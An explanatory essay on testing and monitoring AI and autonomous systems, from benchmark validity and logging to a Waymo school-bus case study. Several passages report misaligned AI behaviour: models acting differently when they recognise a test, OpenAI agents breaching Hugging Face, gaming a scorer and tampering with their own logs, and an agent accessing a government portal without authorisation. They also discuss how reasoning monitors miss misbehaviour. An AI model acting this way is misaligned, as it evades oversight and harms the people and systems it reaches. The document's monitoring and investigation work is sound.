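Language models have so many uses that developers often rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, as evidence that a model will be useful. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Many were presented as measures of a broad ability, such as reasoning, without a clear definition of it or evidence that the tasks required it. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, which are needed even for simple scores. If one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 76, the 4-point difference could easily be chance, because its standard error is nearly 6 points, assuming the results are independent.

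METR studied whether code that passes a benchmark is good enough to use. In the study, reported in March 2026, open-source maintainers, who decide what enters a project, reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected roughly half. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted, so METR adjusted its estimate for this strictness, which would otherwise have made the AI changes look worse than they were. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can revise a change after a maintainer comments on it.

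Language models can also recognise that they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models took hidden, forbidden actions less often if they believed they were in a test and more often if they didn't. Training meant to prevent such actions had reduced them in o3 from 13% of cases to 0.4%, but the researchers couldn't rule out that better recognition of tests explained part of the improvement.

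Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate will be 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.28%, less than a third of the rate in real use. But recognition doesn't explain all of a model's behaviour in tests. In AISI's replays, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person didn't reduce its attacks. Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from records of real work and comparing the results with a sample of what the model does after release.

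### Correct on paper and unfit in use

A system can meet every written requirement and still be unfit for its users, and the first signs often come from how those users behave. Yale New Haven Health's sepsis alerts went off more than 140,000 times in the first ten months of 2023, and staff acknowledged only 13% of them, according to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024). AgileMD sells a competing product, so it had a reason to publicise this. Staff may also have ignored some alerts because they were already treating the patient. Even without knowing the reason, a hospital can see from such a low rate that the alerts aren't working as intended.

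Individual complaints can reveal problems that the totals don't show. In a podcast interview quoted by MedCity News (2021), Anand Habib, a doctor in San Francisco, described a patient with a rapid heart rate and a lung disease that made him breathless. The software flagged him for possible sepsis two or three times a day. He did have both signs, so the model may have been working as designed.

The shuttle could fail in this way without hitting anyone. Its specification requires it to complete 95% of its loops within 15 minutes, so on a day with 60 loops, 3 may be late. Suppose those 3 are always the ones after school closes, when children keep crossing in front of the shuttle and it waits for each one. The operator reports that the shuttle meets its target every day. But a teacher has started standing in the road to hold the children back so the shuttle can pass, and the remote supervisor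 now dismisses the delay warnings without reading them. Parents who used to take the shuttle now drive, which puts more cars outside the school, and eventually the head teacher phones the council.

The operator could have noticed the problem earlier by counting dismissed warnings, asking drivers and teachers what they do to help the shuttle, and reading complaints that don't mention safety. The engineers might then apply the 95% target to each hour of the day instead of the whole day. They would also have to ask the parents whether 15 minutes is soon enough.

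## Making the system observable in operation

To count the warnings that the remote supervisor dismisses, the operator needs a record of each dismissal. The same is true of near misses, late object lists and runtime guard takeovers. Before the shuttle enters service, designers have to choose which of these events to record, because they can't go back and log them later.

### Kalman's definition

In Kalman's control theory, a system's state is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what the system will do next. The system is observable if someone who knows the inputs and measures the outputs for a limited time can always work out the system's starting state.

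Take a shuttle moving along a straight road at a constant speed. Its state consists of its position p and its speed v. After Δt seconds, the position has grown by v × Δt and the speed is the same. Engineers write this as a matrix that turns the current state into the next one:

A = [[1, Δt], [0, 1]]

A second matrix, C, selects what the instrument measures. C gives the current reading in terms of p and v, and C × A gives the next reading. The rank is the number of these equations that add new information. The state has two unknowns, p and v, so the shuttle is observable if the rank is 2.

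| Instrument measures | C (reading now) | C × A (next reading) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | [1, 0], meaning p | [1, Δt], meaning p + v × Δt | 2 |
| Speed | [0, 1], meaning v | [0, 1], meaning v again | 1 |

If the shuttle is at 20.0 metres and then at 20.8 metres 0.1 seconds later, its speed must be 8 m/s. But if the instrument measures only speed and reads 8 m/s twice, the shuttle could be anywhere on the road. More speed readings wouldn't help, because each one gives the same information as the first.

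A rank of 2 means only that the calculation is possible. If each position reading can be wrong by 5 cm, a speed calculated over 0.1 seconds can be wrong by 1 m/s. Over a full second, the error shrinks to 0.1 m/s.

Engineers can't apply this simple test to a neural network or a software agent, but they encounter the same problem there as with the speed readings. An operator could store ten years of the shuttle's speed and brake pressure and still be unable to explain a late stop.

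### From questions to records

A software team can decide what to record by starting from the questions an investigator would ask. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some that METR wants answered after an AI agent misbehaves: which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and how the agent's reasoning changed. METR also wants to know whether the agent tried to deceive people and whether training had reinforced the behaviour.

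For the shuttle, one question is why it braked late. Here are two invented incidents in which the brakes responded after 1 second instead of half a second:

| Event | Slow computer | Missed person |
|---|---|---|
| Camera takes the first image of the person | 0 s | 0 s |
| Perception finishes with that image | 0.9 s | 0.1 s |
| Its object list for that image includes the person | Yes | No |
| First object list that includes the person | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |
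| Brakes respond | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |

The speed and brake pressure are identical in both. The engineers can tell from the second and third rows whether to buy a faster computer or collect more training images, and recording those rows takes only a few bytes per image.

The same approach gives a list of records for a vehicle and for a software agent:

| Kind of record | Shuttle | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
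| Inputs | Camera images and other sensor readings | The request, the standing instructions, and every document or page the agent read |
| Versions | Software, network, map and computer | Model, prompts, tools and settings |
| Intermediate judgements | Object lists, confidence scores, predicted movements | Plans, written reasoning, verdicts of any checking program |
| Actions | Commands, and what the brakes and steering then did | Every use of a tool, with its content and result |
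| Permissions | Speed limits and operating domain in force | Accounts, files and sites the agent could reach |
| Human interventions | Stop orders, dismissed warnings | Approvals, refusals and corrections |
| Time | One clock for all parts | One clock for all parts |

Permissions are easy to leave out of the record because they seldom change. But without them, nobody can tell afterwards what an agent could have accessed, which is usually the first thing the data's owner asks.

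Clocks that disagree make recorded timings wrong, and people notice too late. If the camera's clock runs 0.3 seconds behind the brake controller's, a reaction that took 0.4 seconds will be recorded as 0.7 and seem to break the half-second limit. An agent's records may come from several companies' computers, so they can also show events in the wrong order.

A team that records only a language model's inputs to save storage often can't reproduce its behavior by rerunning it later, because the model generates text partly at random. The same request can lead an agent to delete a file in one run and ask for permission in the next, so the team has to keep the outputs too.

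### Logs, metrics, traces and instruments

Software engineers generally sort these records into logs, metrics and traces. A log entry describes one event, such as "supervisor dismissed delay warning, 15:42:07". A metric is a number tracked over time, such as dismissed warnings per hour. A trace links everything that happened to one item as it passed through the system. For example, each camera image might get a number that perception, the decision logic and the brake controller all attach to their entries. An engineer would use these numbers to put together the table of the two late stops.

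Metrics take little storage and are useful for raising an alarm, but they don't show what caused it. When dismissed warnings rise from 2 an hour to 9, somebody has to read the logs to find out that the increase happens after school.

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends "cognitive instrumentation" for autonomous systems. Engineers build in tools that record the system's picture of its surroundings and the steps leading to its decisions, and other tools that display the results and highlight uncertainty. Testers then deliberately change the surroundings and watch how the internal picture responds. The aim is to tell whether a problem comes from a coding error, an inadequate algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor.

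According to the guidebook, the instruments are expensive to build and produce more data than people can easily handle, the results may still not make an AI component understandable, and resources for the method are lacking. Observation also takes computing time. On a shuttle whose computer is already close to its limit, heavy recording could delay the object list, so engineers should measure reaction times with the recorder running.

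### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on sale and oversee its use. The provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. These duties were postponed and take effect in December 2027 and August 2028.

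The Act mostly lets the provider decide what the logs contain. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result.

Recorders in road vehicles have a longer history. An event data recorder keeps a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data from around a crash, and the EU has required one in every new car since July 2024. In the United States, recorders are optional, but any that manufacturers fit must meet a federal standard. In December 2024, the American regulator adopted a rule extending the pre-crash record from 5 seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten readings a second.

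A United Nations regulation requires cars with automated lane keeping to have an additional recorder. It logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles add other events to this list, such as messages to and from a remote operator.

These recorders mainly help establish how the vehicle moved and who was in control. If a shuttle recorded only the legal minimum, investigators probably could not tell whether its computer was slow or had failed to detect the person. Its designers should record what the law requires and use their own hazard analysis to decide what else to record.

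### An alarm for drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that makes earlier evidence less applicable. A dirty lens, a new school timetable or a software update may cause it. Operators need an alarm that detects drift without going off every week.

Suppose reviewers check 500 randomly chosen encounters between shuttles and people each day. They count the ones in which perception took more than 0.3 seconds to report the person. The shuttle can still stop in time after such a delay, which normally occurs in 1% of encounters, or about 5 of the 500. The alarm goes off if a day's count reaches 12.

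At the normal error rate of 1%, chance alone produces 12 or more errors on about 0.5% of days, which means about two false alarms a year. If the error rate doubles to 2%, the alarm has a 30% chance of going off each day, so it catches the change after about 3 days on average (1/0.3).

The fleet of fifty has only about 55 real demands a day. A reviewer who checks just those, say 50 a day, has a much harder job:

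| Cases checked | Alarm at | False alarms a year | Average time to catch a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 a day | 12 errors in a day | 2 | 3 days |
| 50 a day | 4 errors in a day | 0.6 | About 8 weeks |
| 50 a day | 3 errors in a day | 5 | 13 days |
| 50 a day | 10 errors in ten days | 1 | 18 days |

In eight weeks, the operator could have replaced the software twice. Lowering the threshold helps, but it also produces a false alarm about every ten weeks, which somebody has to investigate. Adding up ten days at a time gives a better trade-off than the daily alarm with a threshold of 4, because the daily alarm doesn't take into account that the previous day was also slightly worse than usual.

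A fleet-wide count can also hide a fault in one vehicle. A separate alarm for each shuttle could catch it, but if each of fifty alarms goes off falsely twice a year, staff will get about two false alarms a week and may start to ignore them. One compromise is to compare the shuttles with each other. If shuttle 17 suddenly reports a quarter fewer people per kilometre than the rest, it probably has a dirty camera. If all fifty report fewer than usual, the cause is more likely to be a school holiday or the latest update. This check doesn't need reviewers, so it can run on every journey.

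### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that arose within weeks of each other in the software that runs its Claude models.

The earliest fault began on 5 August 2025, when the system started sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work between servers, and at the worst hour, two days later, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. The system also tended to send a person's later messages to the same server, so some users repeatedly got worse answers while others saw nothing wrong.

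On 25 August, a wrong setting caused some models to produce stray characters, such as Thai or Chinese in English answers. At about the same time, a code change exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip. The bug could exclude the most likely next word from a model's choices. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

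Anthropic tested its models regularly and tried changes on small groups of users first, but the tests did not detect the problems users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it can still answer a test question correctly. The test results were also noisy. Users had begun to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints until late in the month.

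A small fault can be hard to detect from the overall error rate. In a hypothetical system, misrouted requests fail half the time and all others fail 1% of the time. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall error rate rises only from 1% to 1.4%, and an alarm set at 12 errors in a daily sample of 500 would take about 20 days to go off. Engineers who sorted the same 500 cases by type of server would find about 2 errors among 4 misrouted cases every day, but they could do this only if each record included the server.

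Anthropic's privacy controls also slowed diagnosis. They limit when engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and Anthropic had no clear way to match complaints with its recent changes. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were running.

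Engineers corrected the misrouting on 4 September, a month after it began, but the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve users. It also asked people to keep sending complaints, which seems right, since users noticed the problem before any of its instruments detected it.

### Two intrusions found late

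OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI connected the attack to them on 20 July. In between, Hugging Face announced a break-in. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its role after it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and discovered that they were already invalid.

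Different people at OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. When a security team dealt with a related outage in early July, its leaders didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

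OpenAI also had programs that monitor models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible but somewhat generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitor using what it learned from this incident. A fairer test would use an incident the monitor's designers had never seen.

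On 27 June, the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI now expects the people on call to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This will interrupt some harmless work, so the rule will last only if false alarms are rare enough for people to put up with it.

The other intrusion took longer to find. An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates this to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time, and gives the later steps from documents tabled in parliament:

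| Interval | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency in charge | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the agency's staff finding it | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office hearing of it | 9 days |

OpenAI found the access by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The evidence had existed since June, but nobody had looked at it. OpenAI said it found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. The Australian government hadn't noticed the access either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the inquiry to examine why.

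Better instruments would have shortened only the longest interval. The others depended on when OpenAI chose to write and how often someone checked an inbox meant for tips from the public. Operators also have to keep logs long enough to allow for delays like these. Six months of logs would have covered both incidents, but an operator that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had nothing to review in August.

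### Looking inside the model

Engineers can also examine the numbers inside a neural network while it runs, which is part of a field called interpretability. They commonly use a probe, a small program trained to read a single fact from those numbers, such as whether an image contains a person. If the shuttle misses somebody behind a sheet of cardboard, and a probe detects the person in the network's early layers, the later layers must have lost the information. If the probe detects nobody, the engineers should first check the camera and the training images.

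A probe trained to detect people may instead have learned to detect something that usually accompanies them, such as a pavement. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the network, which may not use it. Engineers can check whether it does by altering the numbers that encode the information and seeing whether the output changes, though this takes much more work.

Storing all of these numbers for every image would be too expensive. Engineers can recalculate them later if they have kept the image and the exact version of the network, which is another reason to record both.

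Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and people can read it without special tools. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts that included this reasoning. Forlini reports that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Media accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test, but securing those answers better would not have removed the agents' motive to fool the scorer.

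Written reasoning can also show whether an agent recognised a limit. OpenAI quotes one agent that described its plan as "arguably unauthorized" and still saw a reason to continue. Someone reading only a log of its actions couldn't have told whether it had misunderstood the limit.

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. Developers who penalise suspicious reasoning may make the record even less complete. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its newest model's reasoning was harder to monitor.

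A monitor that reads a model's reasoning needs recalibrating for every new model, because the share of misbehaviour it catches can change. Engineers can plant known cases of misbehaviour and measure how many the monitor flags. If it flags 95 of 100 for the old model, 19 real alerts suggest about 20 incidents. If it flags only 70 of 100 for the new model, the same 19 alerts suggest about 27. A team that didn't recalibrate would think nothing had changed. Planted cases may also be easier to spot than real ones, so even the corrected figure could be too low.

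Neither instrument is reliable enough to support a safety claim alone. The agent's reasoning is the better place to start an investigation, because anyone can read it and it often suggests what to examine next. Investigators should then check the explanation against what the agent did.

### Storage and privacy

The shuttle's cameras and other sensors might produce 50 megabytes a second. The fleet of fifty runs 200,000 hours a year, so keeping everything would take 36 million gigabytes. The operator could divide the material like this:

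| What the operator keeps | Gigabytes a year |
|---|---|
| Everything | 36,000,000 |
| 1% of driving, chosen at random | 360,000 |
| 40 seconds around each of 20,000 demands | 40,000 |
| Object lists and commands for all driving, at 10 kilobytes a second | 7,200 |

The last three together take about 1% of the space. The weak point is detecting that a demand has occurred. If perception alone triggers the recording, the system won't save encounters in which perception missed someone. The guard's separate sensor, a hard brake, a jolt and a stop order should each trigger it too. The random 1% gives the engineers some chance of finding what all of these missed.

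Each shuttle produces about 2,000 gigabytes of data a day, so it could also keep the past week's data on board before overwriting it. If a cyclist phoned on Thursday to complain that a shuttle nearly hit her on Monday, the operator could still retrieve the recording.

People may object to the logs an AI system keeps. An agent's logs can contain customers' medical or financial details and, like street cameras, can record people who never agreed to it. A large archive also attracts thieves, as well as officials who want to use it for other purposes.

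A reasonable compromise is to blur faces in the random sample and keep unblurred video only for triggered clips. Engineers can't use blurred images to reproduce a failure, because the perception system may respond differently to a blurred face. The operator could let a few named people view the unblurred clips for a stated reason, record each viewing, and delete the clips on a fixed date unless an investigation is open.

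Anthropic's experience shows that privacy controls make faults harder to diagnose. It planned tools for investigating the reports that users choose to send, and it relied more on its own test requests, which contain no private information. It did not open up everyone's conversations. These methods will miss faults that appear only in conversations nobody reports. An operator who accepts this limitation should say so in the assurance case.

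### Keeping the logs out of reach

Logs are of little use if the system they describe can change them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions during the July incident. They seem to have been trying to mislead the automatic scorer, but an altered log would mislead a human investigator just as well. Axios reports that the agents also read credentials belonging to OpenAI's security-monitoring tool.

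An ordinary fault can destroy records. A full disk may stop the recording, or a crash may erase the last few seconds, which are the ones investigators most need.

The log should therefore be on a separate computer, under an account that the monitored system can't use. The system may add entries but not change or delete them. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that anyone who alters an old entry must also recalculate every later code. Sending the latest code to an outside organisation every hour would expose even this recalculation.

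A system can still send a false entry, so wherever possible the record should come from something the system doesn't control. Network equipment can record which sites an agent contacted. The shuttle's recorder can have its own clock and battery and take readings directly from the brake sensors.

Missing signals should also trigger an alarm, because a shuttle that reports no trouble may have a broken recorder. Each part can send a short signal every second, and if one is missing, the shuttle should stop at its next stopping place. The operator can test this by removing a few minutes of records from a test vehicle without telling the reviewers and timing how long they take to notice.

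## One case examined through all five disciplines

Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had their red lights flashing and their stop arms out, sometimes after stopping first. A stop arm is an extendable sign on the bus's left side, and all American states require drivers to stop for a bus showing both signals. Much of what the public knows about this fault comes from cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas.

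### From Atlanta to a second federal inquiry

The first widely known event happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, describes how a taxi with no safety operator on board approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. The taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and away along its left side. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports Waymo's explanation that the lights and stop sign weren't visible from the taxi's angle and that the taxi kept a safe distance from the children. This explains the approach better than the rest of the manoeuvre, which took the taxi past both of the bus's extended arms.

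NHTSA learned of the event from a media report and opened an inquiry on 17 October. Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

On 20 November the Austin school district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its taxis had made 19 illegal passes since the school year began, an average of 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district that software updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would suspend service during those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5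 December but would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already received the new software, between 5 and 17 November. The district's five November cases could therefore have involved taxis still waiting for the update, a possibility Waymo's letter had apparently not made clear.

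That explanation doesn't work for later cases. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports a 20th citation by 1 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* gives four more dates (11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January), which brings the total to 24. The NTSB, which had investigated the Tempe crash, opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026.

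On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the update was an adequate remedy and what caused the incidents after it. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Neither agency appears to have announced a conclusion by early December.

### The morning of 12 January

The best-documented event is the one in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account. It took place at about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning in Austin:

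1. A school bus stopped to pick up students on a road with two lanes in each direction and no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.
2. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
3. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The taxi sent a question to remote assistance, a service in which people advise the vehicle from elsewhere: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
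5. A fourth car passed the bus, in the lane to the taxi's right.
6. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Six vehicles, including the taxi, passed the bus, and none crashed. The taxi is the only one recorded as stopping first.

### What is known, inferred and unknown

| Discipline | Question | Answer | Status |
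|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Did staying stopped take priority over keeping out of a bus's way? | Not reliably, before the November update | Known |
| Specification | Did Waymo's written requirements rank the two? | No public answer | Unknown |
| Verification | Could a remote agent's answer set the taxi moving? | Yes, it seems, on 12 January | Inferred |
| Verification | Had Waymo checked how often agents answer wrongly? | No public answer | Unknown |
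| Testing | Did tests of the August software cover this conflict? | Probably not well enough | Inferred |
| Testing | Did tests of the update replay the reported scenes? | No public answer | Unknown |
| Validation | Did the update work on the street? | Violations continued, at an unpublished rate | Unknown |
| Observability | Who detected the violations? | Waymo's monitoring and the cameras on buses | Known |

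### The duty to stay stopped

Waymo's recall report traces the fault to software features that keep the taxis from holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A taxi waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road while the stop arm was still out.

Both rules are sensible, and they conflict only in certain scenes. A reviewer who applied all the rules to one stopped school bus, as the shuttle's planners did with the hedge, would have had a fair chance of finding the conflict. The features were older than the fault, which appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025. That release changed how the taxis predict other road users' intentions. After that change, the software more often calculated that a taxi was blocking a bus. The November update stopped the taxis from putting that calculation ahead of staying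 stationary. Perhaps Waymo's requirements had always ranked the rules correctly and the code didn't follow them, or perhaps nobody had ranked them.

The fault doesn't account for every violation. Waymo tied 12 citations to it, the earliest from 25 September. Austin had counted 19 violations by 20 November, so at least seven either had another cause or hadn't yet been linked to the fault. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools count violations from as early as May, three months before the August release.

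### The agent in Novi

Waymo says its taxis belong to a class of automated vehicle that is supposed to handle every safety-critical function without human help. Officially, remote assistance provides only information or advice. But on 12 January, the advice seems to have determined whether the taxi moved, so the remote agent was in practice part of the safety system.

If engineers verify the driving software alone, they have to assume that the answers it receives are correct. The software could meet its specification and still pass a bus illegally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taxis ask for help in 1 of every 50 encounters with a stopped school bus, and that agents wrongly answer "No" 1 time in 200. One encounter in 10,000 would end in an illegal pass. At 5,000 encounters a week, that is an average of one every two weeks. Improving the driving software would reduce that rate only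 if the taxis asked for help less often or stopped relying on the answer.

In the questions it sent Waymo on 3 December, NHTSA (2025) defined the system to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to the automated driving. Its first question was about the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a taxi proceed. The remedy in Waymo's recall report a week later was a software update, with no mention of the remote assistance agents.

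It is too early to call the answer a human error, because the NTSB hasn't said what the agent could see. The stop arms may have been blurred or hidden in the video. Four cars had driven past the bus by then, which could have made its signals look inactive.

The shuttle's planners could limit the damage from a wrong answer by letting one supervisor order the shuttle to wait, but requiring two supervisors, answering separately, to let it pass a possible school bus. Both might misread the same blurred video, so the second supervisor would reduce errors less than multiplying their error rates suggests. The shuttle would also wait longer behind a broken-down bus with its lights on, but that seems a minor drawback.

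### Testing the update

Waymo says it deployed the update "following successful validation", but its recall report doesn't list the scenes used or the criteria for success. A proper regression set would include every reported scene, including the Atlanta side street. Since January, it should also include a scene with a stopped bus and a deliberately inserted wrong answer from remote assistance.

In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session, which Waymo described as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". This was sensible, but every taxi already had the update, so the data came too late to be used in it.

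A session like this can't establish much about the rate of violations either. If each car had approached a bus every two minutes, there would have been 240 approaches. If all 240 were completed without a violation, the 3/n rule would support an upper limit of 1 failure in 80. At thousands of encounters a week, that would still allow dozens of illegal passes. A car park also lacks the traffic that was moving around the bus on 12 January.

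### Who noticed

Waymo's own monitoring found some of the violations, including the first event that Waymo ties to the fault. On 22 September, a taxi slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Nobody issued a citation. The Atlanta event happened on the same date, but Waymo doesn't say where the event it reported took place. By October, Waymo's engineers were analysing a rise in such events.

Austin's system for detecting violations was independent of Waymo. All 519 of the district's buses have cameras. A contractor's software picks out possible violations, the contractor's staff filter them, and the district's police decide whether to mail a citation to the vehicle's owner. A district without such cameras could have had as many violations and reported none.

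The overlap between the two lists would give an estimate of how many violations both sources missed, as with METR's two searches for cheating. NHTSA may be able to measure this overlap, because it asked Waymo how the company first learned of each incident.

### Whether most incidents came after the fix

Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's statement that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. In the public counts up to January, most occurred before it. Austin had 19 violations by 20 November and 24 by mid-January. Atlanta reported six by early December and nine by late January. Even if all eight violations added between those counts came after the remedy date, they would be only 8 of the 33.

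News reports of the recall query can be confusing because they put NHTSA's majority claim next to Austin's figure of 19, which is a year old and consists almost entirely of cases from before the update was complete. NHTSA's majority must include later incidents or ones that were never public. NHTSA asked Waymo for every allegation it knew of, including internal field reports that led to no citation, so its list is probably much longer than the districts' lists. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), on an anonymous blog whose writer claims to have read the filing, reports that NHTSA keeps the total confidential.

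NHTSA's claim may well be true, but it doesn't show that the update failed. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the recall query came almost a year after the update. More school weeks, more taxis and more bus cameras would each raise the later count even if the taxis drove better. The relevant measure is the number of violations per encounter with a school bus.

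Here is an invented example. Before the fix, taxis pass 27 buses illegally in 27,000 encounters, or 1 per 1,000. After the fix they pass 33, so 55% of the incidents come after it. The meaning of those 33 depends on the number of encounters:

| Encounters after the fix | Illegal passes per 1,000 | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 165,000 (33 school weeks at 5,000 a week) | 0.2 | Down 80% |
| 33,000 (33 school weeks at 1,000 a week) | 1.0 | None |
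| 16,500 (33 school weeks at 500 a week) | 2.0 | Doubled |

Austin's real figures are too small to show either a clear improvement or a failure. Allowing for holidays, there were roughly five school weeks between the district's letter and mid-January. At the earlier average of 1.5 violations a week, the district would have expected 7 or 8 in that time. It recorded 5, and chance could easily produce that difference.

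An incident after the fix may be unrelated to it. If the agent's answer caused the violation on 12 January, the November update could still have worked as intended that morning.

### Waymo, the district and the regulators

Waymo's strongest point is that none of these events led to a collision. Its taxis could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing the buses, and its safety chief said they safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week. He claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the updates had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers". Waymo later reported "material improvement", and in November 2026 it said it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

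The absence of collisions is reassuring about Waymo's pedestrian detection but weak evidence about the danger. If 1 illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, 24 passes would have about a 98% chance of injuring nobody. (NHTSA is separately investigating a Waymo taxi that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January, apparently with no school bus involved.)

The comparison with human drivers is plausible, because they often pass school buses illegally. Austin's district has issued more than 7,000 citations to vehicles that passed its buses, and Waymo's 24 are about 0.3% of that. Assuming both counts cover the same period, Waymo's taxis did about three times better than everyone else if they made up 1% of encounters with the buses, but about three times worse if they made up 0.1%. Waymo's statements gave no encounter counts that would let outsiders tell which is closer to the truth.

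The district holds Waymo to a stricter standard, the law. Its assistant police chief accepted that 24 looks like "a small drop in the bucket" but pointed out that about 98% of people who got a citation in the first semester didn't get a second. This comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, since one company owns many taxis and each driver usually has one car. But he has a point, because all of Waymo's taxis run the same software, so a citation to one should change how the whole fleet behaves. Children were visible in seven of the first 22 recordings, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*.

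In effect, the district asked Waymo to exclude school-run hours from its operating domain until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. No engineer could honestly guarantee that, and the halt would have removed about eight hours of service each school day. A temporary halt until Waymo could show a low rate of violations per encounter would have been a reasonable compromise. Waymo took a similar precaution in May 2026, when it suspended freeway service because of construction sites.

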